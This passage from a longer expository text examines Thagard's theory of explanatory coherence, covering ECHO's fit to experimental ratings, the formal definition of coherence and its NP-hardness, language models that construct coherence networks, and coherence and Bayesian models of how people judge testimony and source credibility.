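The order of the hypotheses is more informative, and Hoadley and colleagues improved on ECHO there. In the same network, people rated the background claim highest, then Amy's hypothesis, then Sue's. WanderECHO reproduced this order, while standard ECHO put the background claim last. But the match may have little to do with limited attention. The background claim has only one link, so the program seldom visits it, and its activation probably stayed near the starting value, which averaged about .5. The researchers also tried more than 25 combinations of settings before the final comparison, and they warn that extra parameters increase the risk of fitting a model to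 its data after the fact.

### Networks built from people's own explanations

In the zipton study, the experimenters decided what explained what and wrote the texts accordingly. Schank and Ranney (1992), in *Assessing Explanatory Coherence*, took the explanations from the participants instead. Ten Berkeley students with little or no training in physics predicted the path of a pendulum bob released at the very end of its swing. The bob falls straight down, which surprises most people. The students also explained why each of five other paths might be right or wrong, then rated every belief they had mentioned from 1 to 9.

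The researchers removed the ratings from the transcripts, along with any remark that revealed how strongly a student believed something. Coders who had not seen the ratings then turned each transcript into a network, following a guide to the words that signal explanations and contradictions. ECHO predicted the students' ratings almost as well as it had in the zipton study, and networks that different coders made from the same transcript gave acceptably similar results. This is better evidence than the earlier correlations, because the coders could not adjust a network to fit the ratings. Ten students are a small sample, though, and the gap between observations and conjectures could raise these correlations too.

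Trials are a harder case because the evidence is long and contradictory. In the story model of psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, a juror first arranges the evidence into a story about what happened and why. The juror also forms an idea of what each possible verdict requires, and chooses the verdict that best fits the story. If several stories are possible, the juror prefers one that is coherent, covers the evidence and has no good rival. The model does not define these qualities exactly, and Byrne (1995) used ECHO to do so in *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*.

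Byrne modelled the decisions of two of Pennington and Hastie's participants, who had watched the same videotaped testimony. Frank Johnson had admitted killing Alan Caldwell, and the jurors had to choose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and not guilty. Juror 109 voted not guilty and Juror 128 voted for first-degree murder. Byrne turned each juror's story into a network and linked it to the requirements of the four verdicts. In Juror 109's network, "not guilty" finished highest, at .34, with first-degree murder next at .12. In Juror 128's network, first-degree murder finished highest, at .56, and second-degree murder finished at .49. Adding the testimony did not change which verdict finished highest in either network.

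ECHO can thus reach opposite verdicts on the same testimony. Thagard had not attempted this in his own simulations of trials, which used one network per case. ECHO also treated the witnesses differently, accepting all of Johnson's testimony in Juror 109's network and rejecting almost all of it in Juror 128's.

Matching two verdicts is still a modest achievement, because once a juror's story has Johnson stabbing in self-defence, the verdict nearly follows. The hard part is explaining why the juror built that story, which ECHO takes as given. Byrne also acknowledges that the case would be stronger if the stories each juror rejected were less coherent than the ones they kept. In Juror 128's network, ECHO accepted both murder charges, though a juror can choose only one, so Byrne had to take the charge with the highest activation as the verdict.

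### Is a simpler explanation better?

Later experiments have concentrated on simplicity. In a 2007 study that Khemlani and colleagues describe, Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain the symptoms of sick aliens. People found one disease that caused all the symptoms a more satisfying explanation than two diseases that together caused them.

Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017) distinguishes two measures of an explanation's simplicity, the total number of causes and the number left unexplained. If a virus causes a fever and the fever causes a headache, the headache has two causes, but only the virus is unexplained. Across four experiments, people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes. ECHO is closer to this finding than Pacer and Lombrozo suggest when they group Thagard with those who count every cause. It weakens links only when hypotheses jointly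 explain something, so it does not penalise a chain in which each cause explains the next.

Probability could also explain these preferences, as it could with Cheryl. Researchers can test this by telling participants how common each cause is. Suppose 1% of patients have disease A, while diseases B and C each affect 20%, independently of each other. Then 4% of patients have both B and C, so if A alone and B with C would produce the symptoms equally reliably, the two-disease explanation is four times as probable. The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* notes that people often favour the simpler explanation more than such figures justify, but questions whether simplicity itself is the reason.

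Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity beyond probability*, argue that simplicity does more than help people estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. Using simplicity in this further way need not be irrational. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 participants and concludes that people rely on simplicity to be right, not to save effort.

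The preference is also less general than the early studies suggested. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults one simple and one complex explanation, and found that the preference depended on how the causes were connected and what people knew about the probabilities. Small differences between scenarios may matter too. Johnson and colleagues found in 2019 that people thought the evidence more likely under a complex explanation than under a simple one. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* used very similar scenarios and found the opposite. A further study then examined whether the wording was responsible.

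The most direct challenge comes from explanations that people write for one another. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues collected some from the internet, including the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and expected readers to prefer the simpler ones. Instead, readers gave higher quality ratings to the explanations they rated as more complex. Improbable Research's *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) quotes a correlation of .49. Longer explanations on a forum may also be better informed, so this result alone could mislead, but Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* reports that a follow-up with controlled materials confirmed the finding.

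Thagard's theory can accommodate part of this. Read and Miller (1993), in *Explanatory Coherence in the Construction of Mental Models of Others*, point out that ECHO trades simplicity against breadth. If one hypothesis and a pair of hypotheses explain the same two facts, ECHO should favour the single hypothesis. As facts accumulate that only the pair can explain, ECHO eventually favours the pair. Real events have many details, and an explanation with several causes may explain more of them. If people still prefer several causes when one would explain everything, ECHO's rule for simplicity is wrong for those cases.

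### Effects that nobody has checked

People often do not know whether everything an explanation predicts has happened, and this can reverse their preference for broader explanations. Khemlani and colleagues studied this with invented spells. In one problem, one spell causes lumps and spots, and another causes lumps, spots and bumps. A patient has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. On problems like this, 30 participants named the narrower spell as the most satisfying explanation 72% of the time and the broader one only 7% of the time. When a patient had a symptom that only the broader spell could cause, participants nearly always chose that spell, so they had understood the task.

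Another group judged how likely the unchecked symptoms were, and their answers gave no sign that they took "we don't know" to mean that a symptom was absent. In a further version, the instructions stated that each spell always causes its symptoms and that both are equally common, so participants had no reason to assume that the narrower spell was more common. They now had to pick the more likely spell, and they picked the narrower one 80% of the time.

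On those assumptions the two spells are equally probable, because each was certain to produce the lumps. ECHO does not predict the preference either. If the network contains only the observed lumps, each spell explains one fact and they tie. If it also contains units for the spots and bumps, but gives them no data priority, ECHO slightly favours Homorula because of its extra link.

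## Coherence as the greatest weight of satisfied constraints

ECHO's results depend partly on details of the program, such as its decay rate, that have nothing to do with how well beliefs fit together. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore defined coherence without referring to a network. Their definition specifies which way of accepting and rejecting a set of beliefs is best, but not how a person or program might find it. We can use the definition to check whether ECHO finds the best way and to ask how hard it is to find.

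### The definition

A coherence problem consists of a finite set of elements, E, and constraints between some pairs of them. A positive constraint joins two elements that fit together, and a negative constraint joins two that resist fitting together. Each constraint has a weight, w, that represents its strength. A solution puts every element into one of two sets, accepted (A) or rejected (R).

A division satisfies a positive constraint if both elements are in the same set, whether that is A or R. It satisfies a negative constraint if one element is in A and the other is in R. The coherence of the division, W, is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies:

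W = (sum of w_ij over positive constraints with i and j in the same set) + (sum of w_ij over negative constraints with i and j in different sets)

The most coherent division is the one with the highest W. It may still violate some constraints, since satisfying all of them is often impossible.

In explanatory coherence, the elements are propositions and Thagard's principles supply the constraints. The definition also applies to decisions, where the elements are actions and goals. A positive constraint joins an action to a goal it would help achieve, and a negative constraint joins actions that can't be done together, such as being in Paris and being in London. The definition applies to impressions of people too, where the elements are traits and stereotypes. Thagard and Verbeurgt give the example of a Mafia nun, whom we expect to be moral because she is a nun and immoral because she is in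 the Mafia.

### Solving the wolf network exactly

The wolf network has three positive constraints. Two join the wolf hypothesis (H1) to Anna's report (E1) and to the dead deer (E2), and the third joins the husky hypothesis (H2) to Anna's report. The only negative constraint is between the two hypotheses.

No division satisfies all four. H1, H2 and E1 form a triangle with two positive relations and one negative, which is unbalanced by Cartwright and Harary's rule, so at least one of its three constraints has to fail. If every weight is 1, W can therefore be at most 3. Six of the 16 possible divisions reach that score:

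| Accepted | Rejected | W with equal weights | W with ECHO's weights and data links |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, E1, E2 | H2 | 3 | .22 |
| H1, H2, E1, E2 | – | 3 | .20 |
| H1, E2 | H2, E1 | 3 | .18 |
| H2 | H1, E1, E2 | 3 | .14 |
| – | H1, H2, E1, E2 | 3 | .12 |
| H2, E1 | H1, E2 | 3 | .18 |

Each of the first three rows violates one side of the triangle: the first violates the link between the husky hypothesis and the report, the second the contradiction, and the third the link between the wolf hypothesis and the report. The last three rows are the same divisions with A and R swapped. When only pairs of elements have weights, swapping A and R cannot change W, because it doesn't change which elements are in the same set.

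This symmetry would be very strange in a person. In their textbook chapter *Coherence*, Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) imagine someone who flips all her beliefs at once, so that she now thinks the moon is made of cheese and denies that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands. By this measure, she is exactly as coherent as before.

The last column of the table uses ECHO's weights: .04 for each explanation, .06 for the contradiction, and .04 for the link between each observation and the evidence unit, which always counts as accepted. One division now scores higher than all the others, and it is the one ECHO settled on. It accepts H1, E1 and E2 and rejects H2, which earns .08 for the wolf hypothesis's two explanations, .06 for the contradiction and .08 for the two observations' links to the evidence unit, or .22 in total. Accepting everything gains .04 for the husky hypothesis's explanation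 but loses .06 for the contradiction, so it scores .20. None of the ten divisions outside the table scores more than .18.

The data links put the first two rows ahead of their mirror images, which reject both observations. The contradiction's extra weight puts the first row ahead of the second. If the contradiction also had a weight of .04, those two rows would tie at .20.

### Pure, foundational and discriminating coherence

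Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem pure if it favours no particular elements, as in the column with equal weights. In a foundational problem, certain elements are always accepted. In a discriminating problem, certain elements are favoured but can still be rejected if they fit badly enough with the rest.

Blokpoel and van Rooij turn these descriptions into formulas. Let D be the set of favoured elements. Foundational coherence maximises W over only those divisions that accept everything in D. Discriminating coherence considers every division but adds a bonus, w(d), for each favoured element d that the division accepts:

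W_disc = W + (sum of w(d) over accepted elements d in D)

ECHO's evidence unit works like this bonus, so explanatory coherence is a discriminating problem. A foundational version of the wolf network with equal weights would accept E1 and E2 automatically. That would rule out all the mirror images, but the first two rows of the table would still tie.

Blokpoel and van Rooij give an example of why people need the discriminating version. If you regularly see the prime minister arrive at parliament by bicycle, you will conclude that he cycles to work. If you then learn that he lives in another city and that a camera crew waits for him each time, you may decide that he only wants to appear to cycle to work. A model that guaranteed the truth of your first belief would not allow that change.

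Favouring observations removes only some of the symmetry. The accepted and rejected beliefs in a group can still swap places without changing W if no chain of constraints connects the group to a favoured element. For instance, if the friend's opinions about the afterlife have no connection with anything he has observed, W is the same whether he accepts them or their opposites.

The definition can also recommend accepting a contradiction, because other constraints can outweigh it. In the version of the wolf network with a third observation, that nobody has recorded a wolf near the city for a century, which H2 explains, ECHO accepted both hypotheses. The definition supports this result, since accepting everything scores .28 and the best division that rejects one of the hypotheses scores .26. The contradiction would need a weight above .08 to prevent this, and more evidence for each side would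 raise that requirement. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that a coherence theory of truth might need a stricter rule, since two inconsistent propositions can never both be true. A stricter rule also seems right for a theory of reasonable belief, at least when the person can see the contradiction.

### Why large networks are hard

Each new element doubles the number of divisions. Four elements have 16 possible divisions, and 100 have about 1.27 × 10^30, too many for any computer to check. Another method might avoid checking them all, but there is good reason to think no method is efficient for every network.

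Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For a large family of problems, called NP-complete, an efficient method for any one would yield an efficient method for all. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these.

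The philosopher Elijah Millgram conjectured in 1991 that maximising coherence is intractable. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that it is NP-hard by showing that it includes the NP-complete problem MAX CUT. An example of MAX CUT is seating four guests at two tables so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Suppose the guests are Ruth, Ben, Carl and Dina, and every pair has quarrelled except Ben and Dina. Ruth, Ben and Carl have all quarrelled with one another, so two tables cannot separate all five quarrelling pairs. The best plan seats Ruth and Carl at one table and Ben and Dina at the other, which separates four.

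This becomes a coherence problem if each guest is an element and each quarrel is a negative constraint of weight 1. Accepted guests sit at the first table and rejected guests at the second, so W is the number of quarrelling pairs that the seating plan separates. Any seating problem of this kind converts just as easily, so an efficient method for maximising coherence would also solve MAX CUT efficiently, and with it every other NP-complete problem.

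NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and some networks are easy. If a network is balanced, some division of its elements satisfies every constraint. One pass can find this division by accepting any one element in each separate part of the network and following the constraints from neighbour to neighbour. The difficulty arises when some constraints must be violated and the best choice in one part of the network depends on choices elsewhere. People's beliefs are surely often like this, since most of us have some evidence against things we believe.

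### Five ways to look for the best division

Thagard and Verbeurgt compare five methods. Exhaustive search computes W for every division and picks the division with the highest value. It is the only method that always finds the best division, but it is practical only for small networks.

The incremental method takes the elements one at a time, in any order, and puts each into whichever set adds more to W, given the elements already placed. Thagard and Verbeurgt's rule sends ties to the rejected set. In a pure problem, the first element always ties because it has nothing to fit with, so this rule decides where it goes. In the wolf network with equal weights and the order H2, H1, E1, E2, the method rejects H2, accepts H1, rejects E1 after another tie, and accepts E2. If ties went to the accepted set, all four decisions would be reversed. Thagard and Verbeurgt remark that the method will accept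 H2 if it comes first, but this is true only if ties go to the accepted set.

Order can change the result even without ties. With ECHO's weights and data links, the order E1, E2, H1, H2 leads to the best division. If H2 comes before H1, the method accepts H2 because it explains Anna's report and has no rival yet. It then also accepts H1, because H1's links to the two observations weigh .08 in total and its contradiction with H2 weighs only .06. The method never reconsiders H2. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention and memory may reason somewhat like this. Schank and Ranney found that the order of the two sides made no significant difference, which counts against the suggestion, though their texts were short enough for readers to keep both sides in mind.

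The connectionist method uses a network of linked units, as in ECHO. Researchers often describe such networks as maximising "harmony", the sum of w_ij × a_i × a_j over the links, where a_i and a_j are the activations of the linked units. If every activation were exactly 1 or −1, harmony would equal the weight of the satisfied constraints minus the weight of the violated ones, so the division with the most harmony would also have the highest W. Real activations lie between those values, and the network is not guaranteed to find the best division or even to settle. In practice the method has worked well. Every ECHO network that Thagard and Verbeurgt knew of settled in fewer than 200 cycles, including some with more than 150 propositions. So did the networks of ARCS, a related program that retrieves analogies, although some had more than 10,000 links. ARCS retrieved *Romeo and Juliet* from a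 set of 25 Shakespeare plays when given a representation of *West Side Story*.

The greedy method is the switching procedure that largely matched ECHO. It starts from a random division and stops when no single switch increases W, so it can stop before finding the best division. In the wolf network with ECHO's weights, the division that accepts the husky hypothesis and Anna's report and rejects the wolf hypothesis and the deer scores .18. No single switch improves on this, although switching three elements would reach .22. The method ends at this division from five of the 16 possible starting points. Running it several times from different starting points and keeping the best result would usually solve the problem in a network this small.

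Semidefinite programming is the only fast method of the five with a good guarantee. Michel Goemans and David Williamson developed it for MAX CUT in 1994, and Thagard and Verbeurgt extended it to coherence. It first gives each element an arrow of length 1 in a many-dimensional space. Arrows joined by a positive constraint should point in similar directions, and arrows joined by a negative constraint in opposite ones. This problem is looser than dividing the elements into two sets, and it can be solved efficiently. The method then cuts the space in half at random through the arrows' shared starting point, and the elements whose arrows fall on the same side form a set. On average, the resulting W is at least .878 of the highest possible. The best earlier guarantee for MAX CUT was .5.

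Semidefinite programming also matched ECHO in Thagard and Verbeurgt's experiments, apart from how it handled ties. The greedy method did not match a related program that pairs up the parts of two analogous situations. That program chooses the hypothesis with the highest activation among several rivals, and the greedy method has no activations to compare.

Despite this agreement, ECHO can miss the best division, even in a network of four propositions that is small enough to solve by hand. When the contradiction in the wolf network has a weight of .045, as in an earlier example, ECHO accepts both hypotheses. Accepting both satisfies constraints with a total weight of .20, but rejecting the husky hypothesis gives the best division, with a total of .205.

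### Measuring the coherence of a set of beliefs

W grows with the number of constraints, so comparing two belief networks requires a measure that does not depend on size. Thagard and Verbeurgt's ideal measure is W/W_opt, where W_opt is the W of the best division. In the wolf network, accepting everything scores .20/.22, or about .91. But finding W_opt for a large network requires solving the hard problem of maximizing W.

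They therefore also suggest W/W*, where W* is the total weight of all the constraints. W* is easy to calculate, and is .26 for the wolf network with its data links. The best division scores .22/.26, or about .85, and accepting everything scores about .77. Since W_opt cannot exceed W*, a division's W/W* is never higher than its W/W_opt. A division that scores .95 on W/W* is therefore within 5% of the best, even if the best is unknown.

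A low W/W* can mean that someone has divided the elements badly, or that the constraints conflict so much that every division scores poorly. Deciding each element by tossing a coin satisfies half the total weight on average, so the baseline for judging a score is .5 rather than zero.

Neither ratio measures the coherence of part of a network. Thagard and Verbeurgt would like to say how much more coherent Darwin's theory is than creationism, but do not see how to define this in terms of constraints. Adding up the weights of the satisfied constraints that involve the theory does not work. In the wolf network, the wolf hypothesis gets .08 from its two explanations and .06 from its contradiction with the rejected husky hypothesis, for a total of .14. Without the husky hypothesis, the total would fall to .08, although a hypothesis should not become less coherent because a rival is removed. Thagard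 and Verbeurgt instead use the average activation of the theory's propositions in a settled network, which they call a rough measure.

Another limit is that every constraint joins exactly two elements. Consider three propositions: every animal in the park last night was a dog, Anna took her photograph of an animal in the park last night, and the animal in her photograph was not a dog. Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot. A negative constraint between each pair would make compatible propositions count against each other. It would also make rejecting two propositions as good as rejecting one, since either choice satisfies two of the three constraints. Schoch's complaint that ECHO breaks joint explanations into pairs has the same source.

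Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, outline a way round this, which is to replace pairwise constraints with logical clauses of any length, such as "at least one of these three is false", and look for the assignment of true and false that satisfies the greatest weight of clauses. But someone would have to rate how well each related group of three or more fits together, as well as each pair. Huntsman and Thomas left a working version for future research.

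### Can a shortcut explain what people compute?

Thagard and Verbeurgt regard the fast methods as an answer to NP-hardness because people cannot check every division, but a network of simple units can come close to the best one. Van Rooij and Wright object in a 2006 conference poster, *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, that this confuses two goals. An engineer who needs a coherent division can use a method that usually finds a good one. But a psychologist who says that people compute the most coherent division has to explain how they do it, and a method that sometimes gives a different answer does not explain this.

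The objection relies on a distinction by the vision scientist David Marr. A computational-level theory states what a mental capacity does, as a function from inputs to outputs, and an algorithmic-level theory states the steps the mind takes to do it. The first theory here is that people find the division with the highest W, and the second is that they do so with a network like ECHO. Suppose a person's beliefs exactly match the wolf network with a contradiction weight of .045. The first theory predicts that she will reject the husky hypothesis, and the second predicts that she will accept both hypotheses, so at least one of the theories is wrong about her.

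Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) answer five possible replies in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*. One is that the shortcut has given the right answer in every case tested. They respond that it must still fail in other cases, because otherwise it would be an efficient exact method for an NP-hard problem.

A shortcut must fail on infinitely many networks, though a defender might still say that such failures are rare. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table with the correct answers and have the program check the table first, which would make it an efficient exact method. But the networks on which the shortcut fails could all be far larger than anyone's set of beliefs.

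That suggests a better reply, which is that the theory was only about the networks people actually have. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this could work, but point out that it changes the theory. A defender would have to describe these networks and show that the best division of each is easy to find. The shortcut would then be an exact method for the restricted problem, and no conflict would remain. Thagard and Verbeurgt do not give such a description.

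An approximate shortcut can find a division with nearly the highest W that still differs from the best division on many elements. The .878 guarantee applies only to W. In the wolf network, a division that accepts both that there was a wolf and that there was not would meet it, since its W of .20 is 91% of the maximum, .22. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that, unless NP-hard problems have an efficient solution, no efficient method can guarantee a division that differs from the best one in at most some fixed number of elements. Suppose an efficient method always came within two elements of the best division. In a network of 1,000 elements, only 500,501 divisions are that close to its answer, so a computer could score them all and pick the best. The same procedure would solve every network efficiently.

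The fifth reply is that people have a toolbox of shortcuts, at least one of which works in each case. But if the toolbox were finite, a computer could run every shortcut, calculate W for each result and keep the highest, which would again be an efficient exact method.

Some theorists say that people only behave "as if" they computed such a function. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) consider five interpretations of that phrase and conclude that none avoids the problem.

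They recommend revising the computational-level theory and then proving that the new version is tractable. Requiring less of the solution is not enough to ensure this. In a standard logic problem, finding a true/false assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible is NP-hard, and so, in general, is finding one that satisfies a chosen number of them. Restricting the input can help more. For example, deciding whether all the clauses can be true together is NP-hard in general but tractable if no clause has more than two parts.

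Thagard's simplest revision would be to say that people compute whatever ECHO computes. Van Rooij and colleagues call this kind of move ad hoc but concede that it is consistent. The theory would also keep most of its experimental support, because Schank, Ranney and others compared people's ratings with ECHO's activations, not with the division that has the highest W. But the theory would no longer be that people maximise coherence. W would be a standard for judging how well people and programs do, and ECHO's departures from it would be predictions to test.

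Van Rooij and Wright also object that the definition allows two completely opposed sets of beliefs to be equally and maximally coherent, because swapping the accepted and rejected elements leaves the same constraints satisfied. This objection is decisive against pure coherence but much weaker against the discriminating version, which Thagard and Verbeurgt describe in the same paper and which ECHO implements.

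### Language models that build the network

Researchers have nearly always built coherence networks by hand, which is slow and allows the programmer's choices to influence the result. Huntsman and Thomas used large language models to build the networks instead. The model identifies which propositions are related and rates how consistent each related pair is. A conventional program then finds the most coherent division of the propositions. They call this approach coherence-driven inference.

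To test the first step, they started with networks whose structure they knew. An algorithm converted each network into sentences such as "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", so that two sentences conflicted exactly when the network had a negative constraint between them. They then asked nine language models to reconstruct each network from its sentences. The test used 76 networks of 5 to 23 propositions. Half were sparse, with constraints between about a fifth of the possible pairs, and half were dense, with constraints between nearly three-quarters of them.

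Each reconstruction received a score from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. On sparse networks, QwQ-32B averaged .92 and OpenAI's o1-mini .90. On dense networks, their averages fell to .62 and .69. Phi-4, a small model, did much worse, scoring about .4 on both kinds. Making the sentences uncertain, by attaching a number such as 0.619 to a property, hardly changed the scores. The revised version of the paper, *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, reports that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini reconstructed sparse networks perfectly half the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

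A computer can find the best division of a network of 23 propositions by checking all of them, about 4.2 million if mirror images count once. Errors in the network are more worrying, because a small change to the constraints can turn a nearly best division into the best one.

Huntsman's *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (2025) works through a small example. It takes four propositions as facts: Bob cleans when Alice asks him but complains, he refuses to fix things and complains, he shops without complaint, and Dave behaves very much like Bob. Four hypotheses concern what will happen if Charlie asks Dave to fix the WiFi. The optimiser used the median of 15 networks that o1-mini produced and separated "Dave will do it" and "Dave will not complain" from everything else, so accepting the facts means expecting Dave to refuse and complain. This division satisfies all four negative constraints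 but violates two positive ones, including one between "Dave will do it" and "Dave will complain", which are compatible.

Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, applied the method to real disputes, including the televised argument between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025. GPT-4o extracted propositions from the transcript, and o3-mini rated their consistency five times. Huntsman kept six propositions about ending the war and scored all 32 ways of dividing them into two groups, counting each division and its mirror image as one. His score differs from W only by a constant. The best division scored 1.5, and the next best in his published list scored 0.5. The best division put three propositions in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire on one side, and three about Russia's broken agreements and the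 need for guarantees on the other.

The calculation did not determine which group to accept. Huntsman broke the tie by treating as data the proposition that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and consistently broken agreements. This led to accepting the claim that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless. He had good grounds for calling the proposition a fact, but the result depended on his choice. Automating the constraints therefore removes only some of the freedom of choice that worried critics of ECHO.

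An extracted proposition can also cause trouble by combining claims that belong on opposite sides. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case on segregated schools, the best division grouped three statements by Kansas's lawyer, Paul Wilson, with those of his opponent. Huntsman takes this as a sign that the method mirrored the court's reasoning. But one of the three says both that segregation harms Black children, which supports the opponent's case, and that the harm has no legal significance, which contradicts it. Because the method must accept or reject each proposition whole, the favoured side ends up with both the claim that segregation is unconstitutional and the claim that its harm has no legal significance.

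A more basic difference from Thagard's theory is that the models rate consistency, and propositions can be consistent without explaining or supporting one another. "The living room is hot" and "the living room is bright" get a positive constraint in the benchmark simply because they concern the same room and do not conflict. In Thagard's theory, they would have no constraint unless one helped explain the other or the two together helped explain something else.

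This difference matters when comparing ChatGPT 4's judgments with Thagard's. In 1992, Thagard modelled the decision of the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, who in July 1988 had to judge whether an aircraft leaving an Iranian airfield was an attacking F-14 or an airliner. Huntsman and Thomas asked ChatGPT 4 to rate the 36 pairs of propositions that Thagard had linked, ten times each. They examined the four largest disagreements, judged that the model was right in all four, and called its performance superhuman. In one of them, Thagard had put a negative constraint between "the aircraft was an F-14" and "the aircraft was taking off", although the two are obviously consistent. In a later paper, Huntsman notes that Thagard knew this and treated them as inconsistent "for technical reasons". ECHO can give two consistent hypotheses a negative constraint when they compete to explain the same evidence,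 so a disagreement of this kind need not be a mistake about consistency. A fairer way to test whether a model can build Thagard's networks would be to ask it which propositions explain which others.

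## Testimony and the credibility of sources

People learn most of what they know about the world from other people, so a theory of belief has to explain when they believe what others tell them. In 2005, Thagard extended explanatory coherence to testimony, which is any claim one person makes to another, from a sworn statement in court to a remark about the weather. How people respond to testimony depends partly on source credibility, which is how competent and honest they think the source is.

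### Accepting a claim by default

In *Reasoning with testimony*, Bex and Prakken describe Thagard's account as having two pathways. On the default pathway, people accept a claim almost automatically. They switch to the reflective pathway if the claim is inconsistent with their beliefs or they have reason to doubt the source. They then build a causal model of what they know about the matter and use inference to the best explanation to decide whether to believe the claim. Thagard models this decision with ECHO.

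The default pathway saves a lot of effort. If a colleague says the lift is out of order, people usually take the stairs without asking why she might have said so if it weren't true.

The account is more plausible if people leave this pathway and start to reflect when a claim clashes noticeably with whatever beliefs come to mind as they hear it. Strict logical inconsistency can't be the test. Anna's report of a wolf in the park is logically consistent with everything her friend believes, and he trusts her, so the account, read literally, implies that he will accept the report automatically. A full consistency check would also be slow, since it is another NP-hard problem.

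Readers seem to check quickly whether a statement is plausible. In 2009, Richter and colleagues found that people who had just read a false sentence were slower to give a positive answer in an unrelated task. The source can also affect reading at this early stage. In a 2017 experiment by Foy and colleagues, a character in a short story said something unlikely, such as "There are wolves in the backyard". Participants read the statement faster when the story had introduced the speaker as trustworthy, for example as sober rather than drugged.

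### A network for one report

On the reflective pathway, the fact that someone made a claim is something to explain. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* describes trust in a speaker as a pair of explanations, that she makes the claim because she believes it and that she believes it because it is true. The first is wrong if she is lying, and the second if she is sincere but mistaken.

Suppose Anna's friend remembers that she once reported an otter in the canal and turned out to be right. He also knows that nobody has recorded a wolf near the city for a century. He accepts these two facts, and the fact that Anna made her report, as observations. He then has four hypotheses to accept or reject:

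| Hypothesis | What it explains | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| There was a wolf in the park | Anna's report | "Anna is lying or mistaken" and "there are no wolves in the area" |
| Anna is lying or mistaken | Anna's report | "There was a wolf in the park" and "Anna is reliable" |
| Anna is reliable | She was right about the otter | "Anna is lying or mistaken" |
| There are no wolves in the area | Nobody has recorded one for a century | "There was a wolf in the park" |

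Anna's report fits equally well with there being a wolf and with her being wrong, so the friend has to decide using his other beliefs. ECHO gives each explanation a weight of .04 and each contradiction a weight of .06. The friend can believe Anna by accepting that there was a wolf and that she is reliable, and rejecting the other two hypotheses. This satisfies two explanations and all three contradictions, for a total of .26. He can disbelieve her by accepting the other two hypotheses and rejecting the first two, which also scores .26.

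Now suppose the friend learns that wildlife cameras around the city have never photographed a wolf. The absence of wolves explains this, so disbelieving Anna now scores .30, while believing her still scores .26. The best division rejects both the claim that there was a wolf and the hypothesis that Anna is reliable. The friend now trusts Anna less because of evidence about wolves, although he has learned nothing new about her. If he had instead remembered a second occasion when she was right about an unusual animal, believing her would have scored higher by the same margin.

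It seems harsh to stop regarding Anna as reliable because she called one husky a wolf. This result depends on treating "lying or mistaken" as a single hypothesis that contradicts her reliability. A reliable person can still mistake a dog for a wolf in poor light. If we remove that contradiction, the best division rejects the claim that there was a wolf but keeps the friend's good opinion of Anna. A network for testimony should therefore distinguish lies from honest mistakes, because they should affect what the listener believes next time in very different ways.

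Bex and Prakken model testimony with argumentation schemes, which are rules of thumb such as "if a witness says something, it is presumably true". Each scheme comes with critical questions, and an unfavourable answer, such as that the witness is biased, can defeat the argument. The default of accepting testimony is part of the rule itself, whereas Thagard has a separate pathway for it.

### A Bayesian model of an uncertain source

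The Bayesian calculation in the first section took Anna's accuracy as known. In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model in which the listener is unsure about both the claim and the source's reliability, and revises both beliefs together when a report arrives. A reliable source in this model always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe the model and test it experimentally in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*.

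Let h be the probability of the claim before the report, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source says yes. Bayes' rule then gives two results when the source says yes:

P(claim is true | report) = h × [r + (1 − r) × a] / [r × h + (1 − r) × a]

P(source is reliable | report) = r × h / [r × h + (1 − r) × a]

Suppose r is .70, a is .5, and the claim has a prior probability of .01. Of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true. Reliable sources say yes to 70 of these, and unreliable sources say yes to 15 of the other 30. The remaining 9,900 claims are false. Reliable sources consider 6,930 of these and say no to all of them. Unreliable sources consider the other 2,970 and say yes to 1,485. Of the 1,570 claims that get a yes, 85 are true and 70 were judged by reliable sources. A yes therefore raises the probability of the claim from .01 to about .05,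 and lowers the probability that the source is reliable from .70 to about .04.

The same source does much better with a claim that the listener already finds likely:

| Claim's probability before the report | Claim's probability afterwards | Source's reliability afterwards (.70 before) |
|---|---|---|
| .01 | .05 | .04 |
| .20 | .59 | .48 |
| .50 | .85 | .70 |
| .80 | .96 | .79 |

In both Thagard's theory and the Bayesian model, the content of a claim affects the credibility of its source. Thagard's network produces this effect because the hypothesis that the claim is true competes with the hypothesis that the speaker is wrong. In the Bayesian model, a reliable source is unlikely to say something improbable, so an improbable claim makes its source less credible.

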